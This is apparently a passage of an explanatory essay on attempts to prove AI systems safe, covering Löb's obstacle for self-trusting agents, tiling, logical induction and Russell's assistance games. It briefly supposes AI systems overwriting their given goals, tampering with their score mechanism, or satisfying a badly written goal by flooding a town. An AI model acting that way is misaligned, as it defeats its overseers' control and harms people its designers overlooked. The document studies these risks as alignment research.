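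Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an advanced AI safe. A proof about a real computer depends on the laws of physics, which physicists sometimes revise, and nobody knows how to turn friendliness into a precise mathematical goal. He also thought a designer could guarantee that an AI would keep its original goal only if the AI used an impractical amount of computation, as his own design GOLEM would, and that an intelligent system with realistic resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building simple systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics in experiments. People could then decide whether to go further, and might even pause AI development.

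Goertzel had argued in a later dialogue that random minds were irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build one. A draft titled *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* responded that unfriendliness is still what to expect by default. This is a better argument for the institute than the one about random minds, because it applies to the systems people want to build.

The institute replied that one of the early systems in Goertzel's experiments might undergo a hard takeoff before anyone had learned enough from it. Yudkowsky once wrote that everyone would die if Goertzel's company Novamente ever succeeded. Whether Goertzel's plan is reasonable therefore depends mostly on how fast self-improvement is. If it is slow, people can find and undo errors, as Zhang and colleagues did, but if it is fast enough, they may get only one attempt. In 2010 neither side had evidence that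 could settle how fast it would be.

MIRI later conceded much of Goertzel's case on feasibility. In its 2013 post on the limits of proofs, it also granted that friendliness seemed much harder to specify than security, because friendliness involves a lot of philosophy. But MIRI still valued proofs because they would give people more confidence than they could have without them.

Another critic doubted how much confidence a proof would give. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* points out that a proof of friendliness may be wrong, and that any real AI would have to differ greatly from the theory behind the proof. Yudkowsky himself held that people should assign probabilities even to mathematical claims. These doubts concern the risk that all the proofs share, which is 1% in the example above. If that risk were 50%, proofs would still keep it from growing with each change, but the AI would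 have an even chance of losing its goals.

### Legg's doubt

Another doubt came from Legg's work on prediction programs. He proved that very powerful ones exist, but that because of Gödel's theorem nobody can discover them by mathematical analysis. A 2016 post on the blog Nintil said that a similar proof might rule out provably friendly AI. According to the post, Legg had thought he had a sketch of such a proof about ten years earlier, but it turned out not to be solid.

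A reader replied that Legg's argument concerned proofs that an AI is both powerful and safe. Gödel's theorem prevents the part of such a proof that shows the AI is powerful. But researchers could assume that the AI is powerful and prove that it is safe under that assumption. Similarly, a programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move without proving that it plays well. Nintil's author accepted that this might be possible for simple agents but still saw a big gap between such results and a proof for a general AI. He later added that he had become more optimistic.

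The reader's reply seems right, and it supports Yudkowsky's case more than Schmidhuber's. An AI that wants to preserve its goals needs to prove only that a change does not alter them, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove that the change is useful. A Gödel machine may therefore have to reject some changes that would make it more intelligent, because nobody can prove how good they are.

### What MIRI claimed

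Others besides Goertzel thought that MIRI wanted to build a provably friendly AI, and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote the October 2013 post partly to correct this. He said he couldn't find any example of Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably Friendly", but in October 2014 he added several passages that a reader had sent him. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and of a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". In December 2008 Yudkowsky described an AI whose changes to itself are provably correct or "provably noncatastrophic", and called this the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI.

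These passages are mostly about how the AI changes itself, which supports Muehlhauser's reading that Yudkowsky meant proofs about its internal structure. But they also show that Yudkowsky thought such proofs were necessary. Muehlhauser implied the same in his own slogan, which began "If we prove it correct, it might work" and continued that without a proof, it definitely wouldn't.

In an online discussion in 2014, a MIRI staff member gave a different reason for the institute's interest in proofs. The staff member said that logic was a good language for building simplified models of AI that show what the problems are, while testing would require more knowledge of future systems than anyone had. MIRI wanted a sufficient guarantee that an AI would stay friendly, but did not expect ever to have a definite proof. A critic in the discussion was suspicious because MIRI seemed to have changed its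 reasons but not its research. The two reasons are compatible, though, and a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky had already presented logic as a convenient tool that describes most of the real world poorly.

Nate Soares, Muehlhauser's successor, went further in October 2022, after MIRI had changed its research direction. He doubted that people would be able to prove much about the AI systems that matter, and said that pushing for proofs was not fruitful and never had been. He called it a common misconception that pushing for proofs had been a key part of MIRI's strategy. This last claim is accurate if he meant a proof that a whole AI will behave well, which none of these texts promised. If he also meant proofs about how an AI changes itself, the claim is hard to reconcile with the 2008 posts and the 2013 slogan.

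## Why a proof-based agent cannot simply trust its successor

An AI that proves each of its changes correct, as Yudkowsky wanted, must at some point approve a new version of itself that will rely on proofs of its own. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a simple case, in which an agent builds a successor with the same goal and rules. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves successors like itself, which then do the same, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design does not tile, because a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 prevents such an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself.

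### An agent that acts only on proofs

Consider a program that controls the gates of a dam. Its goal, G, is that the water never goes over the top. The program reasons in a formal theory T, which contains axioms for arithmetic and axioms that describe the dam, the river and the program itself. It may take an action b only if it finds a proof in T of

b → G,

which means "if the program does b, the water never goes over the top".

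Suppose the program can replace itself with a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule, but searches for proofs faster. The successor seems at least as safe as its parent, but the parent's own rule requires a proof of this in T. Let □φ mean "there is a proof of φ in T". The parent can read the successor's code, so it can prove for every action b that

successor does b → □(b → G).

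To approve the successor, it has to prove that

successor does b → G.

To get from the first statement to the second, it needs

□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that the successor might choose. In words, if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

A parent could avoid this step by working out each action its successor will take and proving it safe itself, but it would then gain nothing from the successor's better search. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore wanted a parent to reason about its successor's actions only in general, for instance by checking that the successor's code opens a gate only after finding a valid proof. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

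### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns any theory T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. It states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses three facts about such theories:

- If T proves a statement, T also proves that it has a proof of the statement.
- T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. With a technique of Gödel's, one can write a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). So L means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

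1. L → (□L → φ), by the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □φ, from line 3, because □L implies □□L.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because line 5 is what L means.
7. □L, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the assumption □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

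For the dam, φ is b → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves □(b → G) → (b → G) only for actions it already proves safe. If T proved this implication for every action, it would prove every action safe, including closing all the gates in a flood, and the program could then close them. A parent with a useful theory therefore can't approve its successor by a general argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The parent can still rely on any proof it has seen, because it can check each line. The difficulty is with proofs it has not seen, and a better successor is valuable because it will find such proofs.

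Loosening the rule can easily make things worse. Suppose an action counts as permitted if it is safe or if T proves that it is permitted. T can then prove from the definition that if T proves an action is permitted, the action is permitted. By Löb's theorem, T proves that every action is permitted, without anyone having to prove any of them safe.

### Successors with weaker theories

A theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, meaning that everything the weaker theory proves is true. Let T+1 be T with the added axioms that whatever T proves is true, and define T+2 from T+1 in the same way, and so on. A parent that uses T+5 can approve a successor that uses T+4. But if each successor's theory is one step weaker than the last, the fifth successor uses plain T, and it can approve a sixth only if the sixth uses something weaker still.

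Starting from a stronger theory only delays the problem. A parent could use a theory that contains the axioms of T+n for every n, but its successor would have to use T+n for some particular n. If n were a million, the chain would reach T a million generations later. Mathematicians can define far stronger starting theories, but every descent of this kind ends after finitely many steps.

Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than its parent. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for a hydra of any given height, but it can't prove the single statement that the player beats hydras of every height. If T is Peano arithmetic, a parent that uses T+1 can prove that statement, but its successor, which uses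 T, can't.

### A chain that does not run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried a chain of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, that don't get weaker. Each theory includes T and has axioms that whatever the next theory proves is true, but none directly assumes its own soundness. The theories differ only in their numbering, so T₀ proves that adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof gives a T₁ proof. Since T₀ also has axioms that T₁'s conclusions are true, it proves its own soundness and, by Löb's theorem, every statement.

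They blocked this argument with a condition. Imagine a numbered list of all possible proofs in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Tₙ now assumes that if proof number n does not prove a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁'s conclusions are true. Checking one proof is mechanical, so an agent that uses Tₙ can confirm the condition for its own n and approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. The argument from renumbering fails because the agent can't prove that the condition holds for every n. That would amount to proving ZFC consistent, and the agent's theory is too weak for this.

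MIRI researchers called this chain Marcello's Waterfall, after Marcello Herreshoff. It allows endless generations of agents whose theories all include T. But T₀ also proves that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, which would mean that ZFC is inconsistent. Almost all mathematicians think ZFC is consistent. The theories in the chain are consistent if ZFC is, but Fallenstein pointed out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are not sound.

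### The procrastination paradox

The flaw that makes an agent wrongly think set theory is inconsistent can also stop it from ever doing its job. Suppose somebody has to press a button once, on any day. There is a new agent every day, and each one leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. The first agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. It trusts that whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true, so it concludes that somebody will press the button either way and leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

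The agents never press the button because each one relies on the next to do it, and there is no last agent who must. With a deadline of ten days, the agent on the tenth day would have to press it. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studied agents that treat their future versions as part of the environment. It showed that naive designs either allow this endless postponement or run into the Löbian obstacle.

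No choice of condition can fix a chain like Marcello's Waterfall. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an endless series proves the next one sound, the theories can't be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which also contain numbers larger than every ordinary one. In such a system, the statement that somebody presses the button on day k can be true when k is one of these larger numbers, and that day never comes.

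Fallenstein and Paul Christiano therefore weakened what each theory proves about the next. Under the same condition as before, their Tₙ assumes only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. These theories are sound if ZFC is consistent.

The parent's proof that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent is enough for it to trust the successor's proof about the dam. Suppose the successor proves in Tₙ₊₁ that the water will never go over the top, but it does go over at some time t. If the dam and everything that affects it are computable, one can calculate their state up to t, and the calculation is itself a proof that the water goes over. Tₙ₊₁ contains enough arithmetic to carry out the calculation, so it would prove a contradiction. Since the parent has proved that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can rely on the successor's proof.

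The same argument fails for the button. If the successor wrongly proves that somebody will press it, no finite calculation can expose the mistake, because a press might always come later. The parent therefore has no reason to leave the job to its successor, and it can't approve even a successor that really would press the button. The method works for goals of the form "this never happens" but not, in general, for "this eventually happens".

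Each theory in Fallenstein and Christiano's chain is still slightly weaker than the one before, as Löb's theorem requires. Yet the chain never ends, and from some point on all its theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength. So the obstacle doesn't always force successors to become much weaker, although the first chain suggested it did.

### One theory for every generation

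In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other repair, parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same theory. They added to this theory a symbol k for a whole number about which it has no information, and axioms stating that if k is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves is true with k − 1 in place of k.

In the dam example, the goal becomes keeping the water below the top for the next k days. The successor acts only if it has a proof that its action will achieve this. If k is greater than 0, the parent can conclude that the water will stay below the top for k − 1 days after the successor takes over. The parent can directly check the day on which it builds the successor, which brings the total to k days. If k is 0, there is nothing to prove. Löb's theorem doesn't block this reasoning because the theory doesn't prove that k is greater than 0, and so never proves outright that its own conclusions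 are true.

Induction on k shows that the theory is consistent. If k is 0, the new axioms require nothing, so they are true. If they are true when k is 5, then everything the theory proves is also true when k is 5, which is what the axioms require when k is 6. The same step works from each number to the next, so the axioms are true for every k. People who know this can take k to be as large as they like and conclude that the agents are safe for any number of days.

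Parametric polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox. The agent has to show that somebody will press the button within k days, without knowing k. Since k could be 1, the agent can only show this by pressing the button today, so it does.

Researchers later called the method model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) implemented it in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. They first assumed that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinity so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. This let them construct a model of HOL inside HOL and derive statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". The theory that proves such a statement is stronger than the theory whose proofs it covers, so Löb's theorem isn't violated. Model polymorphism required an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Their work brought the idea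 into a tool that engineers use for practical verification, but it needed much stronger axioms than that verification does.

The method still leaves unclear what k could mean to an agent. An engineer can tell the dam program what a gate is, but no fact about the world determines k. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered the method to show that one can get around the obstacle, not as a proposal for how a real agent should think.

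### Copies and notebooks

By this time there were solutions to both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, so it was hard to say what was still wrong with them. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a summer workshop at MIRI, therefore describes harder tests.

One test is whether an agent can trust a future self identical to it. An agent with a strict safety rule may conclude that it should destroy itself, because it can't prove that it will be safe in the future. Agents that use a waterfall of theories can avoid this by switching to the next theory, but then they want to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code. Agents that use parametric polymorphism pass the test, but Yudkowsky thought they passed it only formally, because such an agent trusts its later self merely for existing at a later time.

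In another test, an agent faces a hard decision and sees that an exact copy of itself has already faced the same one. It could save time by doing what the copy did. But with parametric polymorphism it can trust the copy only about future decisions, not the present one. A reader objected that agents shouldn't pass this test, because if a reliable predictor told an agent that it was about to take some action, the agent could infer that the action must be safe and take it, whatever the action was. The workshop summary therefore adds the condition that the copy did not reach its decision by imitating someone else.

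A third test is whether an agent can trust its own past proofs. Suppose an AI that reasons in a formal system T proves a difficult theorem but is short of memory, so it writes only the result in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it knows that it once had a proof, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general conclude from this that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that an agent should act on "T proves φ" just as it would act on φ, and also on "T proves that T proves φ" and so on, without ever deriving φ itself. In a 2013 paper, he developed formal systems with a predicate for what one may assert, without assuming that every statement either is or isn't assertible. He showed that such a system, if its arithmetic is sound, "effectively verifies its own soundness".

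Weaver's rule lets the agent use its notebook. It is also a natural way to formalize an objection to the whole problem, that an agent only has to act on its successor's proofs and needn't believe their conclusions. But according to *Vingean Reflection*, the rule doesn't overcome the original obstacle. The parent can prove that its successor will act only if T proves the action safe, or T proves that T proves it safe, and so on for some number of repetitions. To approve the successor, the parent would need a proof for a particular number of repetitions, and it can't know that number in advance.

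### What a solution would have shown

In their models, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assumed a deterministic environment, though the agent could be ignorant of parts of it, and a goal written as a logical formula. They offered only a very crude extension to probabilities. A valid proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, so the agent can take suggestions from an unreliable source and act on those that come with a proof. But new evidence can lower a probability as well as raise it, so an unreliable source could make a bad action look good by reporting only the evidence in its favour. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also had no good rule for agents with limited computing power. Such agents can't find the best action, and a rule that accepts any good enough action is too weak.

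Yudkowsky admitted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to a description of how a player with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess. That description isn't enough to build a chess computer, he argued, but someone who can't give it doesn't understand chess well enough to build one. He added that nobody could be sure the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

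A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement objected that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. The reader argued that with so many possible models, work on any one would probably be irrelevant, and researchers could wait until they knew what advanced AI looked like. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model lets people state exactly what it can't do, as the paper had done for probabilities. The reader seems to have been right about this model, since today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks that don't choose their actions by proof. But that does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that the paper made the problem clearer.

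Designers can also avoid the obstacle by vouching for the successor themselves. If they accept T, they can program the agent to approve any successor that has the same proof checker and the same rule. Similarly, engineers doing ordinary verification accept the logic of their tools without having the tools prove it sound. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), argues that people can prove properties of a whole system if the program may modify itself only with changes that carry proofs. But an agent whose checker is fixed can't decide for itself whether a better checker is trustworthy, and Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could improve every part of itself.

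Even a complete solution would have left open whether the agent's goal is a good one. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes reliable reasoning about one's future versions as only one aspect of aligning a self-improving AI with human interests. As with the Gödel machine, the mathematics works for any goal, so a tiling agent preserves a bad goal as reliably as a good one. If the designers of the dam program left the town downstream out of G, the program could keep the water below the top of the dam by flooding the town, and each successor would have a valid proof that its actions achieve G.

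## Self-trust by probability instead of proof

The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling paper ran into the Löbian obstacle because they acted only on proofs. An agent that acts on probabilities only needs its successor's conclusions to be likely. But if the successor reasons the same way, the agent has to reason about its own probabilities, and it was unclear whether any system could do this without contradicting itself.

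### Certainty about one's own probabilities

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that means "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it wasn't. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

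Let P(φ) be the probability that a system gives to the sentence φ. The system's language has a symbol for P, so the system can also give probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The reflection principle states that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

In words, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. If the dam program gives rain a probability of 70%, it is certain that this probability lies between 69% and 71%.

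The counterpart of Tarski's sentence is a sentence G that means "my probability is below p", where p is a number between 0 and 1. There are three cases:

- If P(G) is below p, the principle makes the system certain that it is. That is what G means, so P(G) = 1, which is not below p.
- If P(G) is above p, the system is certain of that too. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0, which is not above p.
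- The only value left is P(G) = p, and here the principle requires nothing that causes a contradiction.

With p = 0.5, the system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it isn't certain which side of 0.5 P(G) falls on. It can know its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. This limit is necessary because if the principle also covered the endpoints, the system would be certain that P(G) is at least 0.5, and would then have to give G a probability of 0 instead of 0.5.

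The principle doesn't determine the probability of every self-referential sentence. Suppose H is the sentence "H has probability above p". The same reasoning rules out every probability for H except 0, p and 1, but doesn't determine which of the three it is. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyse such sentences by proving a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

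Christiano and his colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable P exists, but as Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, this doesn't show how to compute it. The principle also covers only the system's current probabilities. The dam program could have exact information about the probability it assigns to an action being safe, but no grounds for trusting that probability or the one a successor would assign with more computing time.

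### Prices for mathematical sentences

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at MIRI, described a system that trusts its later beliefs and that a computer can run in principle. The system assigns probabilities to facts that follow from what one already knows but that one hasn't worked out. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty, because a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

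"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The prices change every day while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences.

A trader is a program that places orders each day, possibly based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. On any day, a world is plausible if it makes every sentence on the list true and respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the total value of its holdings, including cash, has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and plausible worlds. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

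Suppose that "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover lists the sentence on day 10, the trader could have been down by at most $4.50 before then. It gains 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader doesn't have to know which sentences are true. If a conjecture and its negation both cost 40 cents, it can buy one share of each for 80 cents, and the pair is worth $1 in every plausible world.

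Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets the criterion. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one, adding another each day and limiting what each can lose. It then sets prices for day n so that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, and therefore less than $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no single trader can.

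Such prices exist only because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Over time, a market that meets the criterion prices such sentences ever closer to 50 cents, so in the limit it agrees with what the reflection principle requires for G.

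The market can also give high probability to true claims long before the prover confirms them. For example, a program's output might always be 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to compute. The prover can confirm each output only by running the program, but the market learns the pattern, and by day n it gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2.

In the same way, a market for Peano arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction in proofs of any computable length. But it never becomes certain that the theory is consistent, because it can't rule out a contradiction whose proof has one of the nonstandard lengths that caused the procrastination paradox. It can therefore trust the theory for practical purposes without the consistency proof that Gödel's theorem rules out.

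### Why the market trusts its later prices

The self-trust theorem states, roughly, that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

with an error that shrinks to nothing over time. If the dam program learns that next week it will be more than 95% sure that an action is safe, it should already be at least 95% sure now, even if it currently thinks the action is dangerous.

Self-trust holds because a trader could exploit a market that lacked it. Suppose the market puts a 40% chance on next week's price for φ being above 95 cents. Contract A pays $1 if that happens and φ is true. Contract B pays 95 cents if it happens, whether or not φ is true, so it is worth 38 cents today. With self-trust, A would cost at least as much. Suppose A costs only 30 cents, which implies that φ is only 75% likely given that its later price is above 95 cents. The trader buys A, sells B and keeps 8 cents. If next week's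 price is 95 cents or less, both contracts are worthless. If it is higher, A has become an ordinary share in φ, and the trader can sell it for more than the 95 cents owed on B. The trader gains at least 8 cents either way, so a market that meets the criterion can't keep offering such chances.

By Löb's theorem, a proof-based agent that accepted a similar rule for its own proofs would prove every statement. The market avoids this because the exact theorem blurs the threshold. A later price counts fully only if it exceeds p by a small margin, and partly if it lies within the margin. This matters for a sentence such as "next week my price will be below 50 cents". If its price next week is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the market should not trust that price. The blurred threshold lets the market distrust its later prices for such sentences and trust them for all others.

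The trust extends to the same market on a later day. Trusting a redesigned successor would require a separate argument, for example that its prices also meet the criterion.

### What the limit leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend their algorithm for practical use and described its runtime as "abysmal". To set prices, it goes through a list of all possible sets of prices until one works, testing each set against every way the traded sentences could be true or false. With 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and the number of sentences keeps growing. The algorithm also can't prioritize questions that matter for a decision, so the dam program couldn't make the market work first on whether a gate will hold.

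More computing power wouldn't remove the other difficulty, which is that nobody can say in general when the prices become reliable. Suppose a computable function gave, for every provable sentence and every threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price stays above that threshold. One could then run two searches on any sentence, one for a proof and one for a day when the price is lower than it could be if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence always settles below $1, so one of the searches would succeed and show whether the sentence is provable. No algorithm can decide that for every sentence, so no such function exists.

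The criterion also permits any finite number of mistakes, since a trader can't make an unlimited profit from them. This is harmless in a theory of ideal reasoning, but a single mistake at the dam could flood the town. Garrabrant and colleagues still hoped that the theory would help others design reliable systems by giving them an ideal to approximate. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which nobody can compute but whose idea of rewarding accurate experts is common in machine learning.

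### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

A market of beliefs doesn't choose actions, so it can't tile by itself. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched such proofs for agents that maximise expected utility. There, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version.

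Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the flip, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay.

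Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. An updateless agent evaluates each action using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, so it pays. In Dai's second version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues proved that in a fair world, where results depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. This is because every policy with self-modification has a counterpart without it that leads to the same behavior and so is worth the same.

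They found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, so no version of it ever has to trust another. Their main theorem is about Dai's first version, which chooses its response to each observation separately. Suppose the dam program can rewire itself on Monday so that it will open the gates on Tuesday if the river is high. It can reason as follows:

1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as pretending to do so on Monday and then opening the gates on Tuesday anyway.
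2. This is worth no more than the best pair of actions for Monday and Tuesday.
3. If it leaves Tuesday's choice to its normal rule, it can do at least as well as with that pair.
4. It is certain that it will follow its normal rule on Tuesday.

So on Monday, some action that leaves the program unchanged must be worth at least as much as rewiring it. The program doesn't have to know what it will do on Tuesday, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle.

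The second step is true by definition, but the other three rest on assumptions. The first assumes a version of fairness, with the severe restriction that a self-modification may change the response to only one observation and may not force further changes. Demski and colleagues believe they can weaken this restriction considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent never finishes observing the effects of a permanent change.

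The third step needs two assumptions, one of which rules out failures of coordination between the agent's choices. Suppose an agent presses a green or red button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, the expected value is $4 for red and $2 for green, so it presses red. It would then have a good reason to modify itself.

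The other assumption is that the agent expects its rule to do at least as well as the best specific actions. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also uses self-referential probabilities without showing that they are consistent. The reflection principle might supply such probabilities, but no one could compute them.

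Even with all the assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. The agent may be indifferent, in which case the proof doesn't rule out that it modifies itself.

### The unproven part

A more realistic theorem would give the agent limited computing power, and Demski and colleagues propose starting from logical induction. But an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and Martín Soto built an updateless agent of this kind in 2023, but Demski and colleagues say it wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

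Another problem is that the agent would need a probability for each set of beliefs it might hold later, but a sentence listing all the prices on a given day is far too long to have a price on that day. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified the prices of these long sentences so that each day's change in belief follows from learning the new prices. His conditions are still too weak, because a market can satisfy them while being certain that its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would give a tiling theorem. They expect this theorem to be more realistic but "still woefully unrealistic".

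In an online discussion, Demski said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also considered expected value a better description of how agents act. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, and prove that they tile, than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. He thought Löb's theorem might still matter for how agents cooperate.

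Another participant wanted several people to continue this work, but was more excited about research that assumes some level of the AI's learning algorithm stays fixed. Under that assumption, the AI's desirable properties might be easier to prove. Demski replied that people who don't understand what the algorithm learns can't rule out that it produces agents inside the system with their own views on self-improvement. This is a reasonable worry about trained neural networks, but his theorems assume an agent whose decision rule the designers have written down, so they don't address it.

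## Provably beneficial AI and the off-switch theorem

The dam program would pursue whatever goal its designers wrote down, so no proof about it would catch a mistake in the goal. Russell wanted machines to learn what people want instead. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), an essay for the website Edge, he complained that AI researchers took the utility function as given and said that terrible decisions caused by a bad one weren't the AI system's fault. He thought the field should aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values".

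Russell had in mind inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person's behavior and works out which reward the person seems to be maximizing. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee in the morning, but doesn't learn to want coffee itself. Russell also suggested giving machines very broad initial beliefs about human values and making them averse to risk. He expected such a machine to have a long conversation with people before doing anything serious.

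### The theorem Russell hoped for

In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell said the phrase "provably aligned" was deliberately provocative because it combines proof with human values, which may always remain somewhat mysterious. He hoped to prove that a machine would pick up most of the values that people reveal in their behavior. If it had the basics right, he thought, researchers should be able to show that "it cannot be very harmful".

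He also wanted a proof that a machine could never overwrite the goals people had given it. The proof would be fairly easy for DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, because it can act only inside the game. It would be harder for a robot that could reach the mechanism that reports its score.

For the physical world, Russell suggested very conservative models that give only the limits within which things behave. For example, if the model for the robot that drove into a wall includes only a minimum braking deceleration of 2 m/s², a proof covers both the dry and the wet floor, but the robot has to stay below about 1.5 m/s. Russell conceded that undecidability might be a problem for systems that rewrite themselves and said little was known about how experience would shape the rewriting.

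He later put his approach into three principles, in talks such as *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

King (2020), reporting on one of Russell's lectures, calls these principles informal. They describe what designers should build, but proving a theorem requires a mathematical model of such a machine and the people around it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argued that the machine's uncertainty is crucial because it ties the machine to people. He thought this uncertainty could make AI systems of any level of intelligence "provably beneficial to humans".

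### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, supplied the model. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a robot, and consists of:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
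- a set Θ of possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants;
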